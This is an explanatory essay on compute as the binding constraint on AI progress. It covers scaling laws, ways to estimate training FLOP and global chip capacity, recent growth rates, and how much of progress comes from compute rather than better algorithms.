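# Compute as the limit on AI progress, and how its allocation shapes which capabilities arrive first

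## What does it mean to say that compute limits AI progress?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. The word refers to both the chips and the number of calculations they perform. Researchers count these calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute as one of four inputs to AI, along with data, algorithms and people with the right skills. Many researchers and company leaders think compute matters most of the four and that its supply largely determines how fast AI improves.

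AI companies spend as if compute limits their progress. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that both companies have also been looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, a few percent of the size of the gigawatt projects they are waiting for, because the large projects are running late. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), claims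 more generally that no company working toward advanced AI has ever had enough compute.

In a 2025 commentary for the Brookings Institution, which IAPS quotes, John Villasenor argued that "scarcity fosters innovation." He said US limits on chip exports had pushed Chinese companies toward training methods that need less computing. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, companies would be selling off their chips, and universities, which own few, would be producing a growing share of new algorithms. This is a good answer to the claim that scarcity helps overall, but a weaker one to the milder objection that better ideas or better data would help just as much as more compute.

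### What the chips do

A language model is a neural network, in practice a very long list of numbers called parameters. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an AI chip multiplies the parameters by numbers that represent the text and adds up the results. The chip does thousands of these multiplications and additions at once.

Besides doing arithmetic, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which is sometimes slower. The research group Epoch AI, in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), estimates the time for a job as the time needed for the arithmetic or for moving the data, whichever is longer. Arithmetic takes longer when a model reads a prompt, because it can handle all the tokens in parallel. Memory takes longer when the model writes an answer, because it produces one token at a time and needs its parameters again for each.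 In Epoch AI's example, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips runs a model with a trillion parameters, or about 500 gigabytes, and takes close to a millisecond to fetch them for each step of writing. Hundreds of users can share each fetch, which is why companies serve them in large batches. Compute in the everyday sense therefore includes the memory and wiring that supply data for the arithmetic, though most statistics count only the arithmetic.

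AI companies use chips in three ways. Final training is the run, or series of runs, that produces a particular model. Experiments make up the rest of the research, including trial runs, generating synthetic data, and training models that are never released. Inference means running a finished model, for customers or for the company's own work. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and under a third to serving customers.

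### Where the idea comes from

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), gave the idea its best-known form. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) observes that computing gets exponentially cheaper, but a research project lasts only a few years, so researchers work as if the computing available to them were fixed. If it were, the natural way to improve a system would be to build in what people know about the task. This helps for a while, but eventually it stops helping and a general method that can use more computing overtakes it.

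The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding an understanding of the game. About twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Vision researchers eventually replaced their hand-designed edge detectors with neural networks.

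Four fields are decent evidence, though Sutton picked them as the most prominent examples and did not look for exceptions. The lesson is also about methods, because researchers could not have used the extra computing without inventions such as self-play and hidden Markov models (the statistical technique behind the speech result). Sutton also treats cheap computing as something that arrives with time, which is very different from companies competing for scarce chips.

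OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, mostly because researchers had learned to use many chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. It named algorithms and data as the other drivers of progress, but measured compute because it is much easier to count. That is a fair reason to measure compute, but it doesn't show that compute matters most. *AI and compute* also acknowledged that important breakthroughs still came from modest amounts of compute, and that a huge run sometimes just exposes the weakness of the algorithm.

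### From compute to performance

Two years later researchers could say roughly how much improvement a given amount of compute brings. The arithmetic starts with a rule of thumb from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Take a model with N parameters. To process one token, the chip multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result once, about 2N operations. In training it must then work backward through the network to see how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many again. That makes 6N operations per token, and over D training tokens the training compute C comes to

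C ≈ 6ND

Chinchilla, a model that Google's DeepMind trained in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, would take nearly 19 years to do this. Real training runs get well below a chip's top speed. At a third of top speed, the fraction OpenAI usually assumed for graphics chips in its estimates, a thousand such chips would take about three weeks.

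By the same rule, running a model takes about 2N operations per token, because it needs only the forward step. Training Chinchilla therefore took as much compute as running it on 4.2 trillion tokens. Google recently put its own traffic at 1.2 billion tokens a second, a figure that Epoch AI cites. A model of Chinchilla's size with that much traffic would match its training compute in about an hour.

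A scaling law links these quantities to performance. Researchers usually measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 3%, and halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times as much compute.

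Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a more detailed formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any new compute into a larger model, but Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same training compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every benchmark.

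Their published constants turned out to be off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The corrected formula is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. The advice about growing in step survived, at around 20 tokens per parameter. Starting from Chinchilla and multiplying compute by ten each time, with parameters and data sharing the increase equally, the corrected formula gives:

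| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss above the floor E | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that remains above the floor, so each further reduction of a third takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The lower rows are somewhat uncertain because the largest models used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters.

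Small differences in loss can matter a lot, so a thousandfold increase may achieve more than the last column suggests. For Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.000, only 0.026 worse than Chinchilla's. But on MMLU, an exam-style test across 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. The scaling laws predict loss, but they don't predict how it converts into useful ability, which is messier.

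### When compute is the binding constraint

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that each of their power laws holds "when not bottlenecked by the other two" inputs. Economists would call the bottleneck the binding constraint. Compute is the binding constraint on AI progress if 10% more compute, with everything else unchanged, would speed up progress more than 10% more of any other input.

Gopher is a simple example, if we measure progress by loss and treat parameters and text as the inputs. By the corrected formula, 10% more parameters would have lowered Gopher's loss by 0.0016, and 10% more text would have lowered it by 0.0045. Text therefore limited Gopher much more than parameters did, although most developers in 2022 were still competing on size. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.0027 for parameters and 0.0026 for text, so the two limited it about equally.

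By this definition, an input can be indispensable without being binding. Gopher could not have run without parameters, but it had more of them than it could use well. The binding input also changes as people respond to it, so a claim that compute is binding needs to specify the period it applies to.

Nobody can run the test on a whole company by giving it 10% more chips while freezing its staff, data and ideas, but its spending offers indirect evidence. IAPS cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. A company that spends sensibly shifts money between the two until an extra dollar on either earns the same return. If OpenAI has done so, then 10% more compute, which costs about ten times as much as 10% more staff, should also be worth about ten times as much to it. This is evidence that compute limits progress, but it assumes that OpenAI judges returns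 correctly. It also assumes that OpenAI could hire more people of the same quality at the same pay, which is doubtful in AI research. The compute bill also includes serving customers, which earns money without necessarily advancing the technology.

### How good, how fast and how widely

"Compute limits AI progress" can mean that compute determines how good the best model is at a given moment, how quickly the best model improves, or how many people can use AI and at what price. People often switch between these meanings, but the evidence for each is different.

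The scaling laws bear on how good the best model is. They show that loss falls as compute rises when the training method is held fixed. A model that matched the best general-purpose models of its own time on a small fraction of their compute would count against the claim, as would a run that used far more compute than its predecessors and brought no improvement. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about a tenth of the training cost, thanks to better algorithms and better chips. The same result in 2023 would have been a serious counterexample. Chinchilla is a mild counterexample, since by the corrected formula its recipe could have reached Gopher's loss with a little over 40% of the compute. The claim covers only general models because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, some specialized systems do impressive things with far less compute.

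Daniel Kokotajlo took this meaning to an extreme in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a 2021 thought experiment (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). He asked whether researchers with only the ideas of 2020, but a trillion times more compute, would build AI that changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He put the probability at 90%, and estimated that a well-known forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra implied about 50%. No one can check either number, but the exercise is useful because it makes people state how much they think compute could do without new ideas.

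Whether compute sets the pace of improvement is harder to settle. A model's quality could depend heavily on compute even if most of the gain from one year to the next came from better methods. Strong evidence that compute does not set the pace would be a period in which it stopped growing and models kept improving at the old rate, or one in which it jumped and improvement did not speed up. Some evidence does favor the skeptical view. Sastry and colleagues note that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of work that used about as much data and compute as earlier research had. *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) reports that algorithms became 25 times more efficient at the same tasks between 2012 and 2020. But trends alone cannot separate the effects of compute and methods, because new methods come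 out of experiments that use chips, so a halt in compute might slow the ideas down too. And if IAPS is right that researchers respond to better algorithms by training larger models, those algorithms do not relieve the shortage of compute.

How widely people can use AI depends on the compute available for inference. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run models of a fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand for tokens about tenfold, and it noted that Anthropic had cut customers' quotas at peak hours. The demand figure is rough, since it mixes large models with small ones. Epoch AI also calculated that Nvidia's newest chips alone, as of late 2025, could have served all the world's traffic with a trillion-parameter model if prompts were short or medium-length. Capacity looked thin for the long prompts that coding agents need. Idle chips and falling prices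 with no rationing would count against the claim that compute limits use. So would the situation Kahn (2026) worries about in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, where customers' demand slows and Anthropic still has to pay for the compute it has promised to buy.

A shortage of this last kind is weak evidence that compute limits research. A company can run short of chips for its customers even when more chips would do little for its next model, and the search for 20-megawatt sites was a response to current demand. Anthropic's compute spending is better evidence about the pace of progress. Most of it went to research and development in the same half-year that the company was rationing customers. Presumably Anthropic expected a chip to be worth more there than in the sales it was giving up, though that expectation is one company's judgment rather than a measurement.

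## How is AI compute measured, and how fast is it growing?

AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so most figures are outsiders' estimates, many of them from Epoch AI. Researchers estimate the compute used in a single training run from details of the model or the hardware. They estimate the world's total supply from satellite images of data centers and from data on chip sales, electricity and spending.

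### Estimating a single training run

One method counts operations with the rule C ≈ 6ND. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good example because Meta published enough to check the answer. The model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI has the same figure in its database of models.

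The other method ignores the model and looks at the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. Meta used up to 16,000 H100 chips and reported 30.84 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), or about 80 days with every chip running. With the 16-bit numbers that Meta used, an H100 can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second. Meta reported a utilization of 38% to 43%. At 40%, the sum is:

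(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The second estimate is about 16% higher than the first, which is close for this kind of calculation. Meta's GPU-hours probably include some work outside the main run, such as later fine-tuning.

GPU-hours also convert easily into money. One-year rentals of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At $2 to $3 an hour, Llama's GPU-hours would have cost a renter between $62 million and $93 million. Meta used its own chips, and the estimate excludes staff and earlier experiments.

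Both methods are easy to misapply. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With N set to 37 billion, the rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3.4 × 10^24 in Epoch AI's database. Counting all 671 billion would make the estimate 18 times as large.

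Utilization is usually the weak point of the hardware method. Well-tuned runs reach 35% to 50%, but poorly tuned ones can fall to 10% or 20%, so an outsider who has to guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Peak speed also depends on the number format. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so combining the 8-bit speed with Meta's 40% utilization would double the estimate.

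Developers of closed models such as GPT-4 do not publish token counts or GPU-hours. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is therefore much less certain than its figure for Llama.

### Counting the world's chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) adds up different kinds of chips using a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). It divides a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. For chips that can't work with 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed.

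The broadest count of AI compute is based on chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2023, Nvidia sold about 422,000 H100 and H200 chips, while Google added about 388,000 of its small TPU v5e chips, which amount to only 77,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a world total of over 15 million H100e in January 2026 across all the large chip designers. Together those chips need more than 10 gigawatts of power.

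Chip makers often don't publish exact sales, so these totals rest on financial reports and analysts' estimates. The 90% range for Nvidia's 422,000 chips is 356,000 to 501,000. The evidence is thinner for the Chinese company Huawei, and Epoch AI warns readers not to take its ranges too literally. Epoch AI also assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters from when Nvidia records a chip's sale to when the chip is working in a data center.

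Surveys of data centers show where the chips end up. According to its *Epoch impact report 2025*, Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track construction, power and computing capacity. Large sites are hard to hide, and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a survey can show growth long before the chips are running. It is harder to tell from a survey who benefits. Colossus 1, for example, belongs to SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

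### From gigawatts and dollars to chips

Researchers can estimate how many chips a company runs from its published power capacity. OpenAI has disclosed a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI starts the conversion with the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts on this basis, roughly twice what the chip itself draws. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts per chip and does the work of 2.53 H100s.

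With 1.9 gigawatts, OpenAI could power about 1.3 million H100s or about 910,000 GB200s, which are equivalent to 2.3 million H100e. Its real fleet is a mixture. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resemble what Nvidia was selling at the time. On that assumption, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025.

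| End of year | Power disclosed | Estimated computing capacity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | – | 70,000 to 140,000 H100e |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 384,000 H100e | 276,000 to 485,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25 to 2.19 million |

The first row is a rough calculation from the same specifications. Its low end assumes a fleet of A100s, the H100's predecessor, and its high end a fleet of H100s. The other ranges are Epoch AI's 90% intervals. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's electrical power rose 3.2-fold and its computing capacity about 4.5-fold, because the newer chips perform more computation per watt.

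The largest uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. If the figures cover power for whole buildings, including cooling, less of it reaches the chips, and the 2025 total drops to just over a million H100e. Epoch AI puts the chance of this at 10%.

Spending on compute provides a check on the estimates from power. Dividing a company's yearly compute bill by the price of renting one H100e for a year (8,760 hours) gives the number of H100e it could be renting. At the end of 2024, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year, enough to rent about 209,000 H100e at $1.95 an hour. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, this method gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000, about 30% above the power estimate, though the ranges overlap.

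The two methods agree less well when comparing companies. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but its power capacity at the end of the year was supposedly about 75% of OpenAI's. Perhaps Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for chips designed by Amazon and Google. The power figure also comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which may be unreliable about a competitor.

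### Current growth rates

Most of the rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of November 5, 2026. The rate for the largest data center comes from Epoch AI's record of which data centers have held that position.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5x | about 6.6 months |
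| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49x | 1.7 years |
| Computing capacity of the largest data center, since August 2024 | about 3.3x | 7 months |

The fivefold figure describes the five largest language models at any given time, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of four to six. A longer series, covering 428 notable models of all kinds since 2010, shows similar growth of 4.4- to 4.7-fold.

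Chip sales grew much faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold a year, as companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT's success. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the change is not statistically significant. Nvidia was between chip generations, and its accounts up to July 2026 included no sales of its new Rubin chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its TPU shipments in one quarter that summer to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

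The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. In August 2024, the largest had the equivalent of 80,000. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would be slower growth than the recent pace unless another site reaches that capacity sooner.

Training compute grows because developers use more chips, run them for longer and buy better ones. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has increased 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If costs grow 3.5-fold and runs get 1.4 times longer, the value of the hardware in use at any moment must grow about 2.5-fold. Multiplying the three factors gives:

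2.5 (more hardware) × 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.49 (better chips per dollar) ≈ 5.2

This is close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, although the rates cover slightly different periods. On a logarithmic scale, more hardware accounts for a little over half of the growth, better chips for about a quarter and longer runs for about a fifth. Epoch AI's figure for longer runs is higher, about a third, but it covers a period starting in 2018. On either estimate, most of the growth comes from spending more, and a company can decide to spend more much faster than engineers can improve a chip.

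Training runs can't keep getting longer for long. If a run is very long, a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods will finish ahead. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months and expects frontier developers to reach that in 2027, give or take two years. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

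The table also shows that the largest training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so training runs that grow fivefold a year take a larger share of it each year. That share is still tiny. Grok 4, from July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any known run. At 40% utilization, the world's stock in January 2026, 15 million H100e, could have done that run in just under a day. A single developer has only a small part of the world's chips, so chip supply would limit its runs much earlier.

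### The forecasts of 2018 and 2022

The current pace is slower than the one OpenAI reported in 2018. *AI and compute* found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that made deep learning popular. That is more than elevenfold growth a year. If that pace had continued, the largest run in mid-2025 would have needed about 1.8 × 10^31 FLOP, some 35,000 times as much as Grok 4. All the world's AI chips at the start of 2026 would have taken nearly a century to complete that run.

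CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, argued in 2022 that the growth could not last and that a slowdown might already have begun. It gave three reasons: training was expensive, the supply of AI chips was limited, and very large models caused data congestion between processors. CSET thought developers almost certainly could not overcome all of these problems well enough to sustain the previous decade's growth rate. It expected researchers to shift partly from adding compute to improving algorithms and building more specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

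CSET was right about OpenAI's elevenfold annual pace but much less right about the decade as a whole. By its own count, one of the largest models of 2020, evidently OpenAI's GPT-3, used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is growth of about 5.7-fold a year, so most of the slowdown from OpenAI's rate had happened before CSET wrote. Growth since 2020 has been barely slower, at about fivefold a year.

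The obstacles were real, but companies accepted training costs that rose 3.5-fold a year, chip makers sold far more chips, and engineers learned to run much larger clusters. CSET had advised governments to put more weight on attracting talented researchers than on outspending rivals on computing. That may still be good advice, but CSET based it on a slowdown that has been slight so far. The same obstacles, or shortages of power and chip factories, could slow growth later.

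### What the numbers leave out

The fivefold trend has become harder to check since 2025, because developers of the largest models disclose so little. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If growth had continued at fivefold a year, the largest run would have reached around 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed a run that size in about ten weeks at 40% utilization, if it did nothing else, but nobody outside the companies knows whether any of them did one. Missing runs can also distort the trend, because Epoch AI drops models without a compute estimate from its long series. If the most secretive developers train the largest models, true growth is faster than the fitted trend.

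Compute estimates also depend on what is counted. OpenAI's 2018 chart ended with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, at about 300,000 times AlexNet's compute. Epoch AI's database lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1,400 times AlexNet's compute. The lower figure matches the compute needed to update the neural network on the positions it studied. It apparently leaves out the 29 million practice games that produced those positions. Including them raises the total by a factor of about 200.

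The same question applies to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts and learns from the successful ones. C ≈ 6ND leaves out this compute if D covers only the original training text. The omission was small at first. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that DeepSeek-R1, which added reinforcement learning to V3, took 4.0 × 10^24 in total. Developers have used much more reinforcement learning since then but rarely say how much.

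Training totals also leave out the compute that a finished model uses to answer. A model can solve harder problems without extra training by writing a longer chain of reasoning, but the fivefold trend doesn't include the compute this takes. Training compute is therefore a poorer guide to the overall effect of compute than it was in 2020.

The H100e is a weaker measure for running models because it reflects only peak arithmetic speed. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new chip design, describes memory as a growing bottleneck for inference, especially in reasoning models, which produce long outputs. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with US limits on exports to China, counts as only 0.15 H100e, but it moves data from memory about a fifth faster than an H100. It can therefore be as useful as an H100 when memory speed limits how fast a model generates text.

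Another measure of AI compute is total memory bandwidth, the amount of data that AI chips can fetch from memory per second. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2022, compared with an earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year for computing capacity over roughly the same period. The bandwidth figure covers only high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips beside the processor, so it excludes designs such as Groq's that keep memory on the processor.

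*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) combines arithmetic speed, memory and communication between chips in a single index. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies this index to chip sales and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the ordinary 8-bit measure, grew only 2.6-fold. The average H100e could therefore do nearly 80% more agent work than a year earlier, so judging the supply of AI services by H100e alone would miss much of the growth.

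The 4.6-fold figure applies to agents and may not hold for other uses. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that even agents vary widely in the memory they need per calculation, depending on the model and the task. A chip that excels at long coding sessions may offer much less advantage for short chats.

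## How much of AI progress comes from compute and how much from better algorithms?

Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Researchers have also improved their methods over the same period, and both have made models better. To compare the two, researchers calculate a new method's compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to match an older method's performance. Chinchilla's recipe, for example, had a gain of somewhat more than two over Gopher's.

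The gain from a better algorithm may differ between small and large models, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of scale. If the old algorithm needs compute C to reach a given performance and the new one needs C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that scale. Earlier estimates mostly assumed that f was the same at every scale.

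Anson Ho and colleagues made the best known of those estimates in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and concluded that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of about 2.8 a year. Training compute grew roughly ten-million-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives the growth in what researchers call effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 62% of that growth and better algorithms for the rest.

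Ho has since become much less sure of the number. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho explains that the model assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Other estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. This estimate includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms, and from post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model.

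If training compute grows fivefold a year, these rates imply very different shares for compute:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Where the rate comes from | Compute's share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | Low end of Ho's current range | 70% |
| 3x | Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, rounded | 59% |
| 10x | Ho's current best guess | 41% |
| 50x | High end of Ho's current range | 29% |

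So compute could account for most of the progress or for less than a third of it.

### Comparing 809 models

A much higher share for compute comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. Their regression is:

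ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

On the left, y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses. The formula converts it to log-odds because going from 90% to 95% is usually harder than going from 50% to 55%. On the right, β₀ is a constant, c is training compute, and β is the effect of increasing compute tenfold. The term δ depends only on when the model came out, so it captures improvements that spread to all developers. The term ν depends only on who made the model and captures that developer's own advantages, the "secret sauce" of the title. The term ε captures whatever is specific to the individual model.

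They estimated β at 0.79, which means that ten times the compute would lift a model from 50% to about 69%. Between the first year of the data and the last nine months, δ rose by 0.69. Dividing that rise by β gives the equivalent increase in compute as a power of ten. The result is 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5, so shared progress had made training about 7.5 times more efficient by the end of the period.

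The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a score of 30.2%. In the last it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6% and about 5,000 times the compute. The regression divides the improvement like this:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Difference between the two developers | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |
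| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | +2.5 |

The increase in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 predicts a larger improvement than actually occurred, because GPT-4.5 scored worse than expected for its compute and developer. Mertens and colleagues also break down each top model's score, rather than the change between them, and attribute 77% of Llama 2's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. These shares are the basis for their headline claim that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

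They found the reverse for small models. The compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to the 50-fold drop. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. Even two models released by the same company around the same time could easily differ 40-fold in efficiency.

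Some of the efficiency credited to better algorithms comes from the compute behind larger models, whether the company's own or someone else's. Microsoft's Phi models, for instance, were trained largely on synthetic text. When a large model writes the training text for a small one, compute estimates usually include only the small model's training, which makes the large model's compute look like an algorithmic improvement.

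### How solid is the 80–90%?

Mertens and colleagues used data up to March 2025 and left out ten reasoning models because they could not count the compute those models use while answering. When those models are included, progress at the frontier depends less on compute, though compute is still the largest factor. They also found a somewhat smaller role for compute on a mathematics benchmark.

The figure of 5,000-fold growth in compute is a bigger problem. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size, so the figure relies on an estimate by the website LifeArchitect.AI that training the model took 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is eight times as much as Grok 4, which came out later and had the largest known training run. The starting point is also too low. It is Llama 2 70B, the best model in the sample for 2023, but GPT-4 already existed and had used about 25 times as much compute.

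At the usual fivefold a year, frontier compute would have grown about 14-fold between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last, compared with a 7.5-fold gain in shared efficiency. Compute's share would then be about 56%, close to what Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies. The 80–90% figure therefore depends heavily on which two models were at the ends of the comparison.

Mertens and colleagues checked whether the estimated sizes were driving the result by repeating the analysis without them. The top model of the last period was then DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2% and, by their count, 80 times Llama 2's compute. Compute still contributed about twice as much as shared progress. But their figure for DeepSeek-V3, about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, counts all of the model's parameters instead of only the ones it uses for each token. The correct figure is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or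 four times Llama 2's. Using the paper's β, a fourfold increase explains only about a quarter of the improvement from 30.2% to 73.2%. This correction is rough, since fixing the count for every model of this type would change β too, but it makes the check much less reassuring.

The 7.5-fold figure also depends heavily on which models are included. The study's coefficients for the 122 models from major developers imply a shared gain of only about twofold, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. For the larger half of those models, the same calculation gives about 50-fold. The study establishes fairly well that more compute goes with higher scores among models of the same period and developer, but not how much of the frontier's progress came from compute.

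### Improvements that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues used ablation experiments to try to find where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

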